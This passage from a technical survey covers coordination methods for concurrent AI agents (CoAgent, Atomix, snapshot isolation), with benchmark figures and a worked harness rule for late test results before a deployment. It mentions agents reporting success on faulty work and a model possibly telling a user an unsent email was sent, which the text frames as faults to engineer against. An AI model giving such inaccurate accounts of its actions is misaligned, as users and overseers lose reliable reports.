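*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, running each pair ten times. In one pair, one agent repaired a faulty software image on a cluster of servers while another copied the image for a trial release. Without coordination, the trial release kept the faulty image even though both agents reported success.

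| Method | Average speed, all ten pairs | Time in the image example | Correct in that example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1.00× | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | About 1.5× | 31.8 s | No |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Optimistic, with restart | 0.93× | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 32.8 s | Yes |

Locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run. The optimistic method restarted an agent an average of 0.95 times per run and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running one agent at a time. Agents without coordination produced a correct outcome in 13 per cent of runs.

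Khan also found that locking greatly increased token use, but that snapshot isolation, an optimistic method, added far less. Snapshot isolation gives each operation a consistent view of the data and checks for conflicts before saving. It increased token use by about 8 per cent on one workload and had no clear effect on the others, while locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude. Snapshot isolation probably had much less overhead than Lyu and colleagues' optimistic method partly because a conflict in Khan's system discards one round of generation, whereas a conflict in theirs restarts the whole task. Developers can therefore reduce the work repeated in a retry by checking for conflicts after short steps, though shorter steps protect less of the agent's plan at once.

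Khan's default form of snapshot isolation also skips the check when an agent writes nothing to the shared data. As a result, 3 per cent of operations in one workload relied on old values without warning. An agent that reads a price and quotes it to a customer could quote an old price this way, so Khan recommends a stricter form that checks those operations too.

#### Repairing a plan or holding an action

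CoAgent sets an order among agents at the start and doesn't block or restart them. When an earlier agent changes something a later one has read, CoAgent sends the later agent the new value. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. In the image example, the later agent replaced the image and kept the rest of the release.

CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens as running one agent at a time, and its results were correct about 5 per cent less often. In five of 100 runs, the model received the update but was wrong about whether it mattered. Because the method relies on the model to assess updates correctly, it is better suited to changes the agent can repair than to payments or deletions. CoAgent also requires every tool to declare what it reads and writes and, where possible, how to undo its changes. If a tool can't undo its action, CoAgent holds the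 action until all earlier agents have finished.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups related tool calls into a transaction. When the group is complete, Atomix closes the group's list of reads and effects, then waits until no earlier work can still change the same items. It aborts the transaction if something the agent read has changed. Atomix runs reversible actions, such as a refundable booking, immediately and cancels them if the transaction fails, but it holds emails and other irreversible actions until the transaction succeeds.

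In a test with 500 emails that should not have been sent, Atomix sent none. Cancelling earlier steps after a failure let 400 through, and restarting from a saved checkpoint let 200 through. All the methods sent the 500 valid emails. In another test, where tool calls failed 30 per cent of the time, agents using Atomix completed 57 per cent of the tasks cleanly, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for most alternatives. Checkpoint replay reached 53 per cent, but with 30 tasks per method, the difference between it and Atomix is not meaningful.

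Atomix relies on developers to describe each tool correctly, which takes about 17 lines of code per tool. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately described the affected data too narrowly, conflicting changes got through in 66 of 200 trials. The agent receives an acknowledgement that its email is queued, so the harness must later report whether Atomix sent or discarded it. Otherwise the model may tell the user that the email was sent.

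### A test run that finishes too late

Suppose a person asks an agent to deploy the branch `login` if its full test suite passes. The tests start at 14:02 and take 20 minutes. At 14:09, a subagent commits a change to the login code. When the tests finish, the harness has this record (all details are invented):

```
call       c7, background task t3
producer   run_tests, process 8812, started by this harness
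authority  test output: none
           deployment: requested by the person in message m12
time       read branch login at commit a41f, 14:02
           finished and delivered, 14:22
output     1204 passed, 0 failed
waiting    deploy branch login if all tests pass
```

The branch is now at commit `b93c`, so the tests passed on code that is no longer the latest. The harness can apply the result by allowing the deployment, report it to the model without allowing the deployment, or discard it. This rule decides:

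```
when an output arrives:
    if the sender or the call cannot be verified:
        DISCARD it and keep a log entry
    else if the call already has a final result:
        if this output reveals a new side effect:
            REPORT the side effect in a separate message
        else:
            DISCARD it and keep a log entry
    else:
        settle the call with this output
        if it meets the condition for a waiting action,
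           and a person authorised that action,
           and the source is still at the version the tool read:
            APPLY it: allow the action on that version only
        else:
            REPORT it with the version it describes
```

The harness settles call `c7` because it can verify the process and the call has no earlier result. The version check then fails because the tests ran on an older commit, `a41f`. The harness reports: "All tests passed on commit a41f. The branch is now at b93c, which changes the login code. These results do not cover b93c." The agent can rerun the tests or ask the person whether to deploy the older commit.

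If the branch hadn't changed, the harness would have allowed the deployment and given the deployment tool the commit id `a41f` instead of the branch name, so a commit arriving a moment later would not be included.

If the person had pressed Stop at 14:15 but the test process had survived, the call would already have a final result, so the harness would discard the late output unless it revealed a side effect, such as a changed database. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule for tools that start before the user has finished speaking. If the user's later words make a call unnecessary, the system discards the call's unread result, tells the model not to expect it and cancels any calls that depended on it. Discarding the result is safe because only read-only tools may start early.

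Comparing commits can flag a test result as outdated when it is still valid, since `b93c` might have changed only a comment. The harness could compare just the files the tests loaded, but it would need a reliable list of them. A commit id also may not reflect changes outside the repository, such as an updated database, so the record should include the versions of those sources where possible.

The strict rule can cause long delays on a busy branch. If commits arrive at random, once every 20 minutes on average, a 20-minute test run has a 37 per cent chance of finishing before the next one. The agent would need 2.7 runs on average, or about 54 minutes, to get a result for the latest code. Locking the branch would require only one run but would block everyone's commits for 20 minutes. The agent could instead test a separate copy and deploy exactly that commit, leaving newer changes for the next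 deployment. This avoids both the lock and the repeated runs, if the person accepts a slightly older version.

### Compared with running tools one at a time

Running one tool at a time prevents several of these faults without new mechanisms. Calls can't finish out of order, the agent can't edit code while its own tests are running, and no completion notice can arrive while a question to the user is open. This only works if the harness waits for each process to end, because a command that keeps running after a timeout becomes unintended background work.

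Sequential execution doesn't stop other people from changing the branch, prove who sent a webhook, or prevent a web page from influencing the model. A sequential harness therefore still needs rules for consent, and version checks whenever someone else can change its data.

What it costs is time, and Feng and colleagues give a formula for the most that overlap could save. Let *M* be the model's total working time, *T* the tools' total time, and *C* the time taken by the longest chain of tool calls that must run in order. The greatest possible speed-up is

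(*M* + *T*) / max(*M*, *C*)

If the model works for five minutes and the only tool call is a 20-minute test run, the maximum speedup from overlap is 25/20, or 1.25 times. If the 20 minutes consist of ten independent two-minute jobs, the maximum is 25/5, or five times. If the model can't do anything useful until the tests finish, overlap saves no time.

The measured speedups are usually less than fivefold. AsyncFC made software repairs 1.4 times as fast, so a ten-minute task takes about seven minutes. Parallel agents can also do worse than a single agent. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which a single agent scored 57.2 per cent, several agents sharing one workspace scored 55.5 per cent, and several agents with separate copies of the files scored 63.3 per cent.

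A sensible default is to run quick tools and anything that changes shared data one at a time. Read-only calls can overlap safely if the harness matches results by id, and slow jobs can run in the background on a fixed copy of the data. A cautious rule can still save time. In software repair tests, AsyncFC treated every Python or test command as if it could touch the whole repository, so it never ran one alongside the agent's edits, but it finished 1.40 times as fast.
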